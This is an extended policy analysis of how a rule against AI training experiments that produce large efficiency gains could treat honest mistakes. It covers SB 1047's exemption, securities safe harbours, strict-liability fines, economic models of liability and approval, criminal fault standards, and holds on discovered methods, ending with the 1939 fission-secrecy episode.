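A California bill, SB 1047, came closer than the treaty to a full safe harbour. Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024. By June it covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP of computing that cost over $100 million. Developers of these "covered models" would have had to protect them from theft, be able to shut them down and follow a written safety protocol.

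A developer could avoid most of these duties through a "limited duty exemption", described in struck-out text in *SB 1047* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill. The developer had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the model had no hazardous capability and wouldn't come close to having one. Hazardous capabilities included helping someone cause mass casualties with a biological or nuclear weapon, or cause at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer could make this determination before training, and had to certify its reasons under penalty of perjury.

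An earlier version of the bill required the developer to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis, *SB 1047* (2024). That standard is much harder to meet than reasonable assurance, which under the June text did not mean full or practical certainty.

The bill let developers make the determination by comparing a new model with a safe one, instead of predicting from scratch what it could do. A new model qualified if it would perform worse on all relevant benchmarks, and be no more capable in general, than either another exempt model or a model that was too small for the bill to cover and "manifestly" lacked hazardous capabilities. The developer of the strongest model therefore couldn't use the comparison, but could train the model with all the safeguards in place, test it and claim the exemption afterwards.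 Developers of weaker models could then rely on that result.

Comparing two methods is easier than forecasting one method's effect in absolute terms, and a research rule could use comparisons too. Many routine experiments remove a component from a known method. If the complete method has a measured gain of 1.05, a version with a part missing will probably do no better, and a researcher could cite the earlier result as her reasonable grounds. But removing a component sometimes helps, and if each comparison relies on the last, an early mistake can carry over into later estimates. The exemption clause in SB 1047 did not settle what would happen to a weaker model if the exemption it relied on turned out to be wrong.

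The bill treated a developer that made a good-faith error as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of completing training and stopped operating the model until it met the full set of duties. A report under this clause would also protect the developer from a finding that its exemption had been unreasonable.

An exemption was otherwise unreasonable if the developer had ignored a foreseeable risk or a foreseeable weakness in its tests. The bill counted a risk as foreseeable if a standards body or another developer of a comparable model had identified it by the time the model was released. This test is more definite than asking what a reasonable developer would have predicted. However, the other developer didn't need to have published its finding, so a lab could have been at fault for not knowing a competitor's secret. A research rule should count only findings that are public or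 that the authority has sent to every lab.

Another weakness of the 30-day deadline is that it ran from the end of training rather than from the discovery of the error. A developer that found a dangerous capability on day 31 could therefore no longer use the clause and had a reason to keep quiet. For safety incidents such as the theft of a model, the same bill set a 72-hour deadline that began when the developer learned of the incident. A safe harbour's deadline should also begin at discovery, with a separate deadline for carrying out the tests so that labs can't put them off.

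### The catch-22 and the end of the exemption

The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, objected that developers had to test a model to know whether it qualified, but couldn't train it until they knew. The Chamber said the bill put developers in a "perpetual catch-22" and would prevent them from training frontier models.

The Chamber was right that frontier developers could rarely have certified a model before training it, but wrong that this created a catch-22, because the exemption was optional. A developer who couldn't certify a model could still have trained it under the safeguards, unless an unreasonable risk remained. An effect-based research rule does create that catch-22 if it prohibits an experiment and offers no supervised alternative.

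In June 2024 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed deleting the exemption. The committee thought that asking developers to assess a model that didn't exist yet was confusing, and it quoted the Chamber's objection with approval. It also argued that exempting some models above a certain amount of compute made little sense, because the bill assumed such models are inherently risky. Under the change, every developer of a covered model would have to carry out at least a basic risk assessment.

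There is a good case that deleting the exemption made the bill more burdensome without making it much safer. The compute limit was a rough proxy for danger, and the committee acknowledged in its own analysis that models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP might be completely harmless. The exemption would have spared those models. Without it, a company training a model clearly weaker than its competitors' tested models would still have to do all the paperwork. The most capable models, which worried the bill's supporters most, would have needed safeguards during training either way.

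Deleting the exemption did close one gap, though. The bill did not require exempt developers to secure their models against theft or to report a theft. If a developer claimed the exemption by honest mistake, a dangerous model could have been unprotected throughout training and for up to 30 days afterwards, and the forgiveness clause could not undo a theft in that period. A better amendment might have kept the exemption but required basic security for every covered model, because security is cheap compared with a $100 million training run.

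The legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024 without the exemption, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the following month, so the exemption was never tested. Newsom objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. California law therefore kept the test of honest belief and reasonable grounds, but applies it to statements about risk rather than to the results of training.

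### How large a safety margin to leave

SB 1047 required a "reasonable margin for safety" without giving its size. Where a limit is a number, a margin can be one too. If errors in the forecast are normally distributed in logs with standard deviation σ, the highest value a researcher can plan for while keeping the risk of a breach at 5% is

planned value = limit × e^(−1.645σ)

because a normal variable lands more than 1.645 standard deviations above its mean 5% of the time. With σ = 0.10, the factor is 0.848. A weapons designer with a limit of 150 kilotons should therefore plan for about 127, and an AI researcher with a threshold of 1.25 should run the experiment only if she predicts a gain of about 1.06 or less.

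| Error (σ) | Accepted risk of a breach | Highest planned yield | Highest predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 138 kilotons | 1.15 |
| 0.10 | 5% | 127 kilotons | 1.06 |
| 0.20 | 5% | 108 kilotons | 0.90 |
| 0.10 | 1% | 119 kilotons | 0.99 |

The same formula restricts the AI researcher far more. The designer gives up 15% of the permitted yield and can still test a very large bomb. The researcher starts from a gain of 1.0, which means no improvement, and the margin uses up about three-quarters of the distance from there to 1.25 on a log scale. In the last two rows, she can run only experiments she expects to make training less efficient.

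Better forecasts help her much more than a higher tolerance for risk would. Halving the error from 0.10 to 0.05 raises the highest permitted prediction from 1.06 to 1.15, which would just about allow the optimizer. This gives labs a good reason to improve their pilots, but it also tempts them to overstate the precision of their forecasts, which the calibration audit would have to catch.

The allowance of one or two breaches a year also gives a country a reason to leave a margin below the limit. If a country carried out 20 large tests a year, a made-up number, and planned them all for 127 kilotons, it could expect one breach a year, with three or more in about 8% of years. If it planned them all for the limit of 150, it could expect ten a year. The treaty didn't need to specify a margin, because a country that aimed at the limit would soon use up its allowance.

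An AI rule can't simply copy that number. Even if every researcher were honest, the 990 experiments within the 5% ceiling would produce an average of 4.5 crossings a year, and more than two in about 83% of years. The allowance should depend on the total of a lab's forecasts. If a lab expects 4.5 crossings and is allowed ten, it would lose its protection despite being honest in less than one year out of a hundred. A lab with only 20 routine experiments should have a much smaller allowance.

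The size of a breach is a less useful test of good faith. With a 5% margin and σ = 0.10, about one breach in 11 would exceed the limit by at least 10%, reaching 165 kilotons or a gain of 1.375. Large surprises are probably more common than that in AI. A researcher who honestly expected a gain of 1.04 and discovered the next transformer would have made a huge error, but she would not have been more careless than someone who ended up at 1.26. A very large gain should lead the authority to examine her filing closely and restrict the result more tightly, but it should not automatically remove her protection.

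### The safe harbour for company forecasts

American securities law has long protected some people whose predictions turn out to be wrong. Investors often sue when a company misses its own forecast and the share price falls. Rule 175, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 1979, protects certain forecasts unless someone shows that the company lacked a reasonable basis for them or did not make them in good faith. A reasonable basis and good faith are also the first two conditions for a research safe harbour, with the burden of proof on the accuser.

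Congress went further in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, which covers private lawsuits but not cases brought by the SEC. It gives a company two main defences, either of which is enough. The first applies if the company labelled the statement as a forecast and added "meaningful" warnings about what could make the result differ. The second applies if the investors can't prove that whoever made the forecast actually knew it was false or misleading. A federal appeals court therefore held in *Harris v. Ivax* (1999) that a company with adequate warnings doesn't have to show what it believed.

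Warnings make sense for investors, who can decide not to buy the shares, but the public can't opt out of a new training method. If warnings were enough under an AI rule, labs would paste the same sentence about unexpected gains into every filing. Courts have faced a similar problem in securities cases. In *Asher v. Baxter* (2004), an appeals court refused to dismiss a lawsuit early because it couldn't yet tell whether the company had warned investors about the risks it considered most important.

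The 1995 act also does not require companies to update their forecasts. In an AI rule this would be a serious omission, because the first useful thing a researcher can do after a surprising result is report it. The act does withhold protection from a company for three years after certain convictions or court orders for securities violations. That exclusion is worth copying, and an AI rule could apply it to labs that have recently filed dishonest forecasts.

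| Condition | Test ban understanding | SB 1047 exemption | 1995 securities act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest belief | Breach must be unintended | Good faith, certified under penalty of perjury | Unnecessary with meaningful warnings |
| Reasonable grounds | "Every effort" to comply | Must consider foreseeable risks | Not required |
| Prior record | No declared yields until 1990 | Certificate before training | The published forecast |
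| Correction | Consultations on request | Report within 30 days and stop operating | No duty to update |
| Limit on errors | One or two slight breaches a year | None | None, but excludes recent offenders |

The best model for an effect-based research rule is probably Rule 175's test of good faith and reasonable basis, combined with SB 1047's duty to report and stop. The rule should also borrow the test ban's limit on the number of errors, adjusted to each lab's forecasts.

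### Forgiveness doesn't remove the discovery

One objection to a safe harbour is that the new method still exists. This matters much more for AI than for nuclear tests. A test at 160 kilotons gives its designers some extra data, but they have to break the limit again to run another that size. A lab can use a training method with a gain of 1.3 in every model it trains from then on, and can copy it at no cost.

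In the running portfolio, if each of the 4.5 protected crossings improved efficiency by a factor of exactly 1.25 and the gains multiplied, the total improvement would be a factor of 2.7. At the trend of threefold improvement per year, that is 11 months of progress every year. Overlap between the gains would lower that figure, but a rule that forgave all of these crossings and let labs keep the results would hardly slow the field.

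Punishing the researcher would leave the method in existence and give her a reason to hide it. The authority can't contain a method it doesn't know about. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers report 90% of crossings if they are protected and a third if they aren't. Out of 4.5 crossings a year, 0.45 would stay hidden with protection and 3 without it. Protection might also encourage labs to run more experiments, but they would have to run nearly seven times as many to bring hidden crossings back up to 3 a year.

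This argument depends on what happens after the report. SB 1047 required the developer to stop operating the model, while the test ban understanding required only consultations. An AI rule would have to go at least as far as SB 1047 and make a hold on the method a condition of protection. If holds work, the authority can forgive honest errors without giving up much of the rule's purpose.

Some discoveries can't be contained. A researcher can lock away a trained model, but she and her colleagues can't forget a one-line change to an optimizer. The only effective way to control methods like these is to restrict which experiments people may run, so a drafter who wants fewer such discoveries should lower the ceiling on forecast risk and prohibit experiments above it. Lowering it from 5% to 1% would exclude the 90 promising experiments and cut the expected number of protected crossings from 4.5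 to 1.8. The remaining 1.8, all from routine work, would still be worth up to four months of progress a year.

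## Penalising every crossing regardless of fault

Under strict liability, the researcher with the new optimizer is penalised because her gain was 1.3. Her good faith, which a safe harbour would protect, makes no difference. The rule is harsh but simple to apply, since the court needs only the April measurement and doesn't have to establish what she believed in March. Her forecast is irrelevant, so hindsight can't distort the court's view of it.

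### A fine that follows the risk

Suppose the authority detects every crossing and fines the lab $10 million each time. The expected fine for an experiment is then $10 million multiplied by its chance of crossing the threshold.

| Type of experiment | Expected fine for each | Expected fines a year |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | $20,000 | $18 million |
| Promising | $300,000 | $27 million |
| Bold | $5.5 million | $55 million |
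| All | | $100 million |

The optimizer, with a 20% chance of crossing, would carry an expected fine of $2 million. The lab calculates these amounts from its own forecasts and gains nothing by misstating them, whereas under a 3% cut-off it could stay within the rule by reporting 2.9%. Strict liability also rewards every reduction in risk. If the researcher redesigns her experiment to cut its chance of crossing from 20% to 10%, she saves $1 million in expected fines. Under a "more likely than not" standard, she would save nothing.

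Because the fine works as a price, a lab will still run an experiment that it values at more than that experiment's expected fine. It would run a routine experiment worth $50,000 and a bold one worth $8 million, but drop a promising one worth $200,000. That is a sensible result if a crossing does $10 million of harm, but a government that wants no crossings at all would need a much larger fine.

To remove a lab's motive for seeking a crossing, the fine has to be at least as large as what the lab gains from it. At a gain of 1.25, a lab that spends $1 billion a year on training could save 20% of that, or $200 million a year, so it would treat a $10 million fine as a minor expense.

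Such a fine wouldn't deter this lab's routine work, because each routine experiment would carry an expected fine of $400,000 and an expected first-year saving of the same amount. A university group that never trains large models has no such saving. Even the $10 million fine would add an expected $20,000 to each of its routine experiments, about ten times the price of the computing. A run of 10²¹ FLOP takes roughly 700 hours on one H100, or about $2,000 at an assumed $3 an hour. A drafter should therefore scale the fine to the offender's benefit instead of choosing one figure for everyone.

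The $18 million in penalties for routine work is the hardest part of the total to justify, because a lab could reduce it only by giving up 500 routine experiments for each crossing prevented.

### Hidden crossings and labs that can't pay

Once the researcher has measured a gain of 1.3, she can report it, which costs her lab $10 million, or keep quiet. If the authority finds half of all hidden crossings and fines the lab $10 million for each, keeping quiet costs an expected $5 million. Reporting is cheaper only if the fine for a hidden crossing is above $20 million, or above $100 million if the authority finds one hidden crossing in ten.

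A discount for prompt reporting would achieve the same with smaller fines. If a reported crossing costs $1 million, a fine of just over $10 million for a hidden one is enough, even if only one in ten hidden crossings is detected. But the discount also makes labs less wary of running a bold experiment in the first place, because an honest lab's expected fine would fall from $5.5 million to $550,000.

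Fines also do little to deter a lab that can't pay them. A start-up with $2 million can lose at most $2 million, so its expected fine for a bold experiment is $1.1 million. A large company could exploit this by moving its riskiest research into a small subsidiary. Fines could also close an honest small lab. One that runs 20 routine experiments a year has about a 4% chance of a fine that large, even though its fines average only $400,000 a year.

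Compulsory insurance would help with both problems, and insurers would have a reason to check the forecasts. But it may not be available. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, point to recent efforts by major insurers to exclude AI liabilities from corporate policies, and many legal systems don't let companies insure against fines. The authority could instead require a deposit before a lab runs a bold experiment. This would work much like a licence, because labs that couldn't raise the deposit would be unable to run the experiment.

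### Liability or regulation

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) is the standard economic comparison between penalties after the event and rules beforehand. The comparison depends on four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether those who cause harm can pay for it, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

For AI experiments, liability has two advantages over regulation. A lab usually knows its own experiments better than an official does, and liability would cost less to run, since courts would handle about ten crossings a year from the portfolio, while a licensing office would have to read up to 1,000 filings. Regulation also has two advantages. Small labs can't pay large fines and no company could pay for a catastrophe, and a lab could escape liability by hiding a crossing, which is much easier than hiding a factory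 explosion.

The balance therefore depends on the size of the gain. The lower running costs may well be decisive for a gain of 1.3, but the other two considerations probably matter more for an advance as large as the transformer. In a 1983 draft of the same article, Shavell similarly concluded that the law should directly constrain activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment.

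A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), finds that neither liability nor regulation alone reduces risk by the right amount. Regulators know too little about the risk, and liability deters less when those who cause harm might escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay. Using both is generally better. In the portfolio, officials could review the ten bold experiments in advance and rely on fines for the other 990.

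### Why vague standards can deter too much

Strict liability with a clear threshold also avoids a distortion caused by uncertain fault standards. Calfee and Craswell showed that uncertainty about a legal standard can make people either too careful or not careful enough in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission. They followed it with an article, *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986).

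Suppose a crossing does $10 million of harm and an offender who is held liable pays for all of it. The researcher is considering a slightly bolder version of her experiment, which would raise the chance of a crossing from 20% to 21%. The change would add $100,000 of expected harm, so ideally it would also add $100,000 to her expected fine.

| Rule | Increase in her expected fine |
|---|---|
| Strict liability, every crossing detected | $100,000 |
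| Strict liability, half of crossings detected | $50,000 |
| Fault standard with an unknown cut-off between 10% and 30% | $155,000 |

With half of crossings undetected, she is not careful enough. In the last row, the authority detects every crossing, but she pays only if a court decides that her risk was too high. The court's cut-off is equally likely to be anywhere between 10% and 30%, so her chance of being above it is 50% at a risk of 20% and 55% at a risk of 21%. The bolder version raises both the chance of a crossing and the chance that a court will blame her for it. Her expected fine rises from $1 million to $1.155 million, which gives her a reason to be too careful.

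Calfee and Craswell put the two effects into one condition. Let x be the risk she takes, L(x) the expected harm and F(x) the chance that the court's cut-off is below x. At the socially best level of risk, x*, uncertainty makes her too careful if

F′(x*) × L(x*) > (1 − F(x*)) × L′(x*)

The left side is what she gains by making liability less likely, and the right side is the extra harm she expects not to pay for. If 20% is the best level of risk in the example, the left side is $10 million and the right side is $5 million. She is therefore too careful, even though the courts' errors are symmetrical around 20%. Calfee and Craswell show that risk aversion strengthens this effect.

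The traditional advice in economics is to divide the fine by the chance of punishment. That works in the second row, where a fine of $20 million restores the correct increase of $100,000. In the third row it would make matters worse, doubling the increase to $310,000. By their formula, the fine there should instead fall by a third. *Deterrence and Damages* (Craswell, 1999) likewise finds that the traditional advice fails under some common ways of setting penalties.

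Businesses seem to dislike this kind of uncertainty. Baker and Raskolnikov observe in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that large companies will accept less favourable rules as long as the rules are clear. Strict liability provides that clarity only if the threshold, reference method and training scale are all fixed, as they are in the running rule.

A flat fine also gives labs a strong incentive to dispute small differences in measurement near the threshold, because a gain of 1.24 costs nothing and a gain of 1.26 costs $10 million. The fine could instead start at zero at 1.25 and rise with the gain. In Calfee and Craswell's model, a penalty that starts at zero removes the incentive to be too careful, though uncertainty can still leave people not careful enough. For AI, a rising fine would also penalise the largest gains most heavily.

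### A model of penalties for unexpected harm

*Incentives to innovate and social harm* (Immordino, Pagano and Polo, 2011) studies a problem close to the one in this report's running rule. A company invests in research without knowing whether the result will be good or bad for society, and the government may punish it if the result is harmful. The paper calls this penalty "effect-based" because it applies only to actions that turn out to cause harm.

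In the model, a company chooses how much to spend on research, and more spending makes success more likely. If the research succeeds, the company can use its discovery at any scale from zero to a maximum of 1, earning a profit of π for each unit of use. The discovery is harmful with probability β, in which case society loses w_b for each unit. Otherwise society gains w_g for each unit, which is more than the company's profit. The company learns whether the discovery is harmful as soon as the research succeeds. An authority that investigates finds decisive evidence with probability p.

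The government can choose among four policies:

- No intervention lets the company use any discovery.
- Penalties let it use any discovery, but it pays a fine if the authority later proves harm.
- Lenient authorisation requires a review before use and permits the discovery unless the authority finds evidence of harm.
- Strict authorisation permits only discoveries that the authority has found to be beneficial.

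These policies reduce research spending because the company expects to earn less from its discoveries. This effect, called average deterrence, also reduces beneficial research, since the company doesn't yet know what it will find. After a discovery, the policies steer the company towards less harmful uses, which is called marginal deterrence. A good policy produces strong marginal deterrence with little average deterrence.

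Take a social gain of 4, a social loss of 1, a profit of 1 and a detection probability of 0.5. No intervention is best as long as the probability of harm is at most

β_LF = (w_g − w_b − π) / (w_g + w_b) = (4 − 1 − 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.40

The company receives only a quarter of the social gain from a good discovery, so it invests too little in research. Letting it profit from some harmful discoveries makes up part of the shortfall.

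When the probability is above 0.40, the best policy is a fine that limits the scale of harmful use. At a probability of 0.5, the company should use a harmful discovery at two-thirds of the maximum scale. Full scale would earn it another third of a unit of profit, but the authority would catch it half the time, so a fine of two-thirds of a unit is enough to deter it.

The necessary fine grows with the probability of harm. Immordino and colleagues assume that limited liability caps it at the company's maximum profit from the discovery, which is 1 here. The fine reaches that cap at

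β_P = (w_g − w_b − π) / (w_g + w_b − p(2w_b + π)) = 2 / 3.5 ≈ 0.57

From there up to about 0.81, the capped fine no longer limits use enough and does exactly as well as lenient authorisation. Above 0.81, strict authorisation is best.

Average deterrence differs greatly between the policies. When the probability of harm is 0.5, the company spends 83% as much on research under the best fine as it would without intervention, 75% as much under lenient authorisation and 25% as much under strict authorisation. Immordino and colleagues cite some historical support for this effect from a study of the pharmaceutical industry in the 1960s, when the United States tightened its drug approvals. The number of new drugs introduced per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain.

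### When the loss is very large

In the example, leaving the company alone is never the best policy when the social loss is 3 or more. Fines limited to the company's profit then do no better than lenient authorisation, and as the loss grows, strict authorisation becomes the best policy at lower probabilities of harm.

| Social loss | Detection probability | No intervention is best up to | Capped fines work fully up to | Strict authorisation is best above |
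|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.5 | Never | Never | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.5 | Never | Never | 0.05 |

Better detection makes fines useful over a much wider range, so an authority that could monitor training runs reliably would have less need to require authorisation.

Fines fail for large losses because of the cap. Without it, a fine of twice the company's profit would be enough to stop all harmful use at a detection probability of 0.5, however large the loss. A frontier AI company with other income could pay that much, but a start-up whose only asset is the new method couldn't. This is a reason to rely more on fines for large companies and more on prior permission for small ones, although lawmakers usually prefer to exempt small companies from paperwork.

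The model supports leniency mainly because it encourages research investment, and a government that wants to slow AI research would also reject that reason. In a version where companies need no research investment, Immordino and colleagues find that doing nothing is never the best policy. They also find that races between companies strengthen the case for stricter rules, because companies in a race already invest heavily.

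### How well the model fits an experiment

In the model, the company experiments freely, makes its discovery, and only then asks for authorisation to use it. The probabilities in the table are therefore not cut-offs for approving experiments. For the optimizer, the same order would mean a review after the April measurement and before the lab trains other models with the method. Such a review is much more like a hold on use than prior approval of an experiment.

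In the model, harm also comes only from use. That fits reasonably well if the main danger of a better training method is that labs will train stronger AI models with it. But if the danger is that the idea will leak to others, a rule that controls one company's use comes too late.

The fine also works differently in the model, where the company knows whether its discovery is harmful before deciding how to use it. It can adjust its use to avoid punishment, and under the best policy no company ever pays a fine. The researcher with the optimizer can't do this, because she already owes the penalty by the time she knows the gain is 1.3. A flat fine on the crossing therefore deters experiments in general but gives her no reason to handle the discovery carefully afterwards. A fine for each later training run that uses the method would give her that reason.

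Finally, harmful and beneficial discoveries are equally profitable in the model. But under an effect-based research rule, the prohibited result is the one a lab most wants, and the lab may choose its experiments hoping to achieve it. The model therefore probably understates how large the fines need to be. It supports penalising the use of a prohibited method more strongly than penalising its accidental discovery.

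### Later models of approval, withdrawal and liability

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models a company that tests a product, decides whether to launch it, and keeps learning after launch, so it may withdraw the product if bad news accumulates. The government can control the launch, order a withdrawal, or hold the company strictly liable for as long as a harmful product stays on the market. Even if liability and a withdrawal order would remove the product at the same moment, liability leaves the company with less profit, which tends to make it experiment less.

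Whether that is good depends on how much the rest of society gains from a successful product. If the gain is small, Henry and colleagues recommend liability to discourage excessive experimentation. If it is large, they recommend dropping liability and making approval lenient. Supporters of a halt to frontier AI would put capability research in the first category, while people who expect it to cure diseases would put it in the second, and the model can't settle that disagreement.

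Liability also relies on the company's own estimate of the risk. A researcher who thinks her chance of a crossing is 2% when it is really 20% will act as if the expected fine were $200,000 instead of $2 million. Guerreiro and colleagues show that charging AI developers for the harm they cause works if developers and the public hold the same beliefs about risk, and fails if developers are more optimistic. A tax based on expected harm would have to take each developer's private beliefs into account, and developers would misreport them to pay less. Guerreiro and colleagues favour a limited test followed by a decision on wider release. However, they judge the outcome by society's beliefs, so the extra caution would be a mistake if the developers turned out to be right.

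Fines can also discourage companies from looking for harm. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a company that can spend part of its research budget on investigating whether its product is dangerous. If the regulator would allow the product without evidence, the company doesn't investigate, because finding harm would only expose it to a fine. If the regulator would ban the product without evidence, the company could investigate to avoid the ban, but under the heaviest fines it still doesn't, because the fines would take all its profit.

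The researcher with the optimizer has a similar reason not to measure her gain. To restore the incentive to measure, Figueroa and colleagues suggest either allowing bans without proof when the expected harm is small or limiting fines when it is large, though each option somewhat reduces efficiency. An AI authority could do both by banning the use of unmeasured methods and letting labs that measure and report keep some of the benefit.

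Other economists are more favourable to penalties after the event. Gans, in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, models two competing technologies and finds that liability does better than prior restrictions in most scenarios, depending on the size of the potential harm relative to the benefits. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, consider activities that reveal their effects only after they begin and are costly to undo. A new training method is an extreme case because nobody can undo its discovery, which strengthens the argument for acting before the experiment, at least when the possible gain is large.

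### Limits on criminal punishment

American courts accept fines without fault more readily than long prison terms. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), a scrap dealer took rusty bomb casings from an Air Force practice range and sold them for $84, saying he thought the government had abandoned them. The trial judge wouldn't let the jury consider that belief, and it convicted him of converting government property. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, holding that Congress had not removed the traditional requirement of intent merely by leaving it out of the statute.

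The Court acknowledged an exception for "public welfare offences", such as selling impure food or adulterated drugs, where legislatures had long punished people without proof of fault. The penalties were usually small and did little damage to a person's reputation. The exception can extend to company executives. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president, who had been fined $250 for rodent contamination in a company warehouse, because he had the authority to prevent or correct it.

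*Staples v. United States* (1994) concerned a much heavier penalty. Police found that someone had modified a man's rifle to fire automatically, which made it a machine gun that he had to register. He said it had never fired automatically while he had it. He faced up to ten years in prison under a law that didn't mention knowledge. The Supreme Court held that the government had to prove he knew about the features that made the rifle a machine gun, partly because the sentence was so severe.

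Under *Staples*, prosecutors would probably have to prove that the researcher working on the optimizer knew her method had a gain of at least 1.25. As under any knowledge standard, she could go to prison for using or repeating the method later, but not for the first experiment. If an American law copied the wording of MIRI's draft treaty, which has no fault standard, and added long prison terms, courts would probably interpret it as requiring knowledge.

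Both decisions interpret statutes, so Congress could try to overrule them by stating clearly that fault doesn't matter. Canada's constitution sets a firmer limit. In *Re B.C. Motor Vehicle Act* (1985), the Supreme Court of Canada held that an offence can't carry a possible prison term if it allows no defence of reasonable care. For pollution and similar offences, Canadian courts usually acquit defendants who prove that they took all reasonable care. An AI law could adopt the same compromise, requiring the lab rather than the prosecutor to produce evidence about its forecasts. A drafter who wants liability without fault would be safest limiting it to fines on companies.

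### The upset defence in water-pollution permits

American water-pollution law imposes strict liability but allows a narrow excuse. Under the Clean Water Act, a factory needs a permit to discharge waste into a river, and it can owe civil penalties for exceeding the permitted amount even if it was careful. Because treatment equipment sometimes fails for reasons the operator can't control, federal permit rules allow an "upset" defence for exceptional incidents that cause unintentional and temporary breaches.

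The factory has to prove the defence. It must identify the cause, show that it was operating the plant properly, notify the authorities within 24 hours and take any required steps to limit the damage. The defence doesn't cover poor design, lack of maintenance or operator error. A factory that keeps no records or reports late therefore loses the defence, and the government doesn't have to prove carelessness.

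Two of these conditions don't fit the optimizer case. Her equipment didn't fail, and the experiment may have been run perfectly, so the only cause she can identify might be that an idea worked better than expected. The breach also isn't temporary, because the lab still knows the method. An AI version of these conditions would have to accept a well-founded forecast in place of a mechanical cause and require the lab to stop using the method.

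If that version covered honest forecasts of 3% or less, it would excuse an expected 4.5 crossings a year in the portfolio. Expected fines would fall from $100 million to $55 million, and all the remaining fines would be for the bold experiments. Legislators should write the defence into the law itself. In 2014 a federal appeals court struck down a similar defence that the Environmental Protection Agency had added to its air-pollution rules, because Congress had left penalties in private lawsuits to the courts.

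The upset defence also excuses only breaches of limits based on what treatment technology can achieve, not breaches of the stricter limits that protect the river's quality. A drafter could copy this division by excusing unexpected gains just above 1.25 but never gains above 2. However, researchers would then have the strongest reason to hide the discoveries the authority most needs to know about.

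## Holding back publication and use after a crossing

By April, the researcher with the new optimizer has reported a gain of 1.3 and stopped work, as a stop clause requires. A safe harbour may protect her from punishment, but her lab still has the method. A hold is needed to stop the lab from sharing or using it.

### What a hold has to cover

A paper is only one of the ways in which a method can spread.

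| What the lab holds back | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| Paper or patent application | Outsiders learn how the method works |
| Code and training logs | Outsiders get a working copy |
| Weights of the trained model | Outsiders learn little about the optimizer but can use the model |
| Talks, e-mails and conversations | Outsiders learn the idea, or just that it works |
| Use in the lab's own training | The lab trains stronger models, and outsiders learn nothing |

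The last row matters most because a frontier company with a gain of 1.3 can do $1 billion worth of training for about $770 million, whether or not it publishes the method. Holding back only publication might even help the company, because the law would then stop its staff from telling competitors about the method. It would mainly hurt university groups that need publications and never train large models.

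News that a method works can also be valuable. If a rival hears that somebody has found an optimizer with a gain of 1.3, it knows the search is worth the money. A hold should therefore cover the size of the gain as well as the code.

### Containment in the draft treaty

Article IX of MIRI's draft treaty requires each government to set up "secure infrastructure for reporting and containment of inadvertent discoveries" and to share the reports with the treaty's Research Controls division. The article doesn't define containment or specify how long it lasts or whether the discoverer may keep using the method.

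It also gives the job to the same national agency that punishes restricted research, so a researcher would have to report her accident to the office that could penalise her. The article suggests that inspectors monitor the jobs and whereabouts of people who have previously worked on restricted topics, which might then include her. Both provisions discourage reporting. American aviation avoids the first problem by having pilots report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, which can't fine them, instead of to the aviation regulator, which can.

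Sharing full reports would also carry the same risk of leaks to rival countries as filing detailed research plans. The lab could instead report the size of the gain and keep the method under seal.

Scher proposes separate checks on publication and use. Organisations and researchers at high risk of doing prohibited work would submit their results to the verification authorities before publishing, and automated classifiers could speed up the review. Scher notes that computer scientists sometimes work semi-publicly, such as in open code repositories, and that people in high-risk fields would have to stop doing this. If the researcher had uploaded her code every evening, the optimizer would have been public before anyone measured its gain.

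To control use, operators of monitored computing clusters would submit their training code, and reviewers would check that every algorithm was either already known or irrelevant to frontier AI. Scher is thinking of a covert project that makes a discovery on a small hidden cluster and then tries to exploit it on a large one. The same check would stop the optimizer's lab from using a held method in its main training runs. Reviewers wouldn't need a description of that method, because they could reject any relevant algorithm that wasn't on their list of known ones.

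The check can't cover unmonitored chips, as Scher acknowledges. The 16 H100s that MIRI's draft lets anyone keep could repeat the full run of 10²¹ FLOP in about two days. A lab could also secretly train a small model with the held method and use its output to train a larger one, whose code would look ordinary. Scher suggests testing models for capability gains that permitted inputs don't explain. But such a test could at most justify an investigation, because researchers can't reliably predict capabilities from inputs and models can increasingly detect tests.

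### The fission papers

Physicists organised the best-known hold on research results, at first without government involvement. In February 1939, weeks after news of nuclear fission reached New York, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris. He warned that if fission released neutrons, a chain reaction might make bombs possible, and that physicists might need to keep their results secret. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, Szilard and his friends proposed that authors send papers to journals as usual, to establish who was first, but delay printing, while cooperating laboratories exchanged the manuscripts privately.

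Leading American and British physicists agreed to hold back publication, but Joliot's team refused, and that one refusal was enough to defeat the plan. The French doubted that everyone would keep to it, and a news release had wrongly suggested that Americans had already published the main result. On 22 April *Nature* printed the team's estimate of the number of neutrons per fission. The paper prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and both countries began official research.

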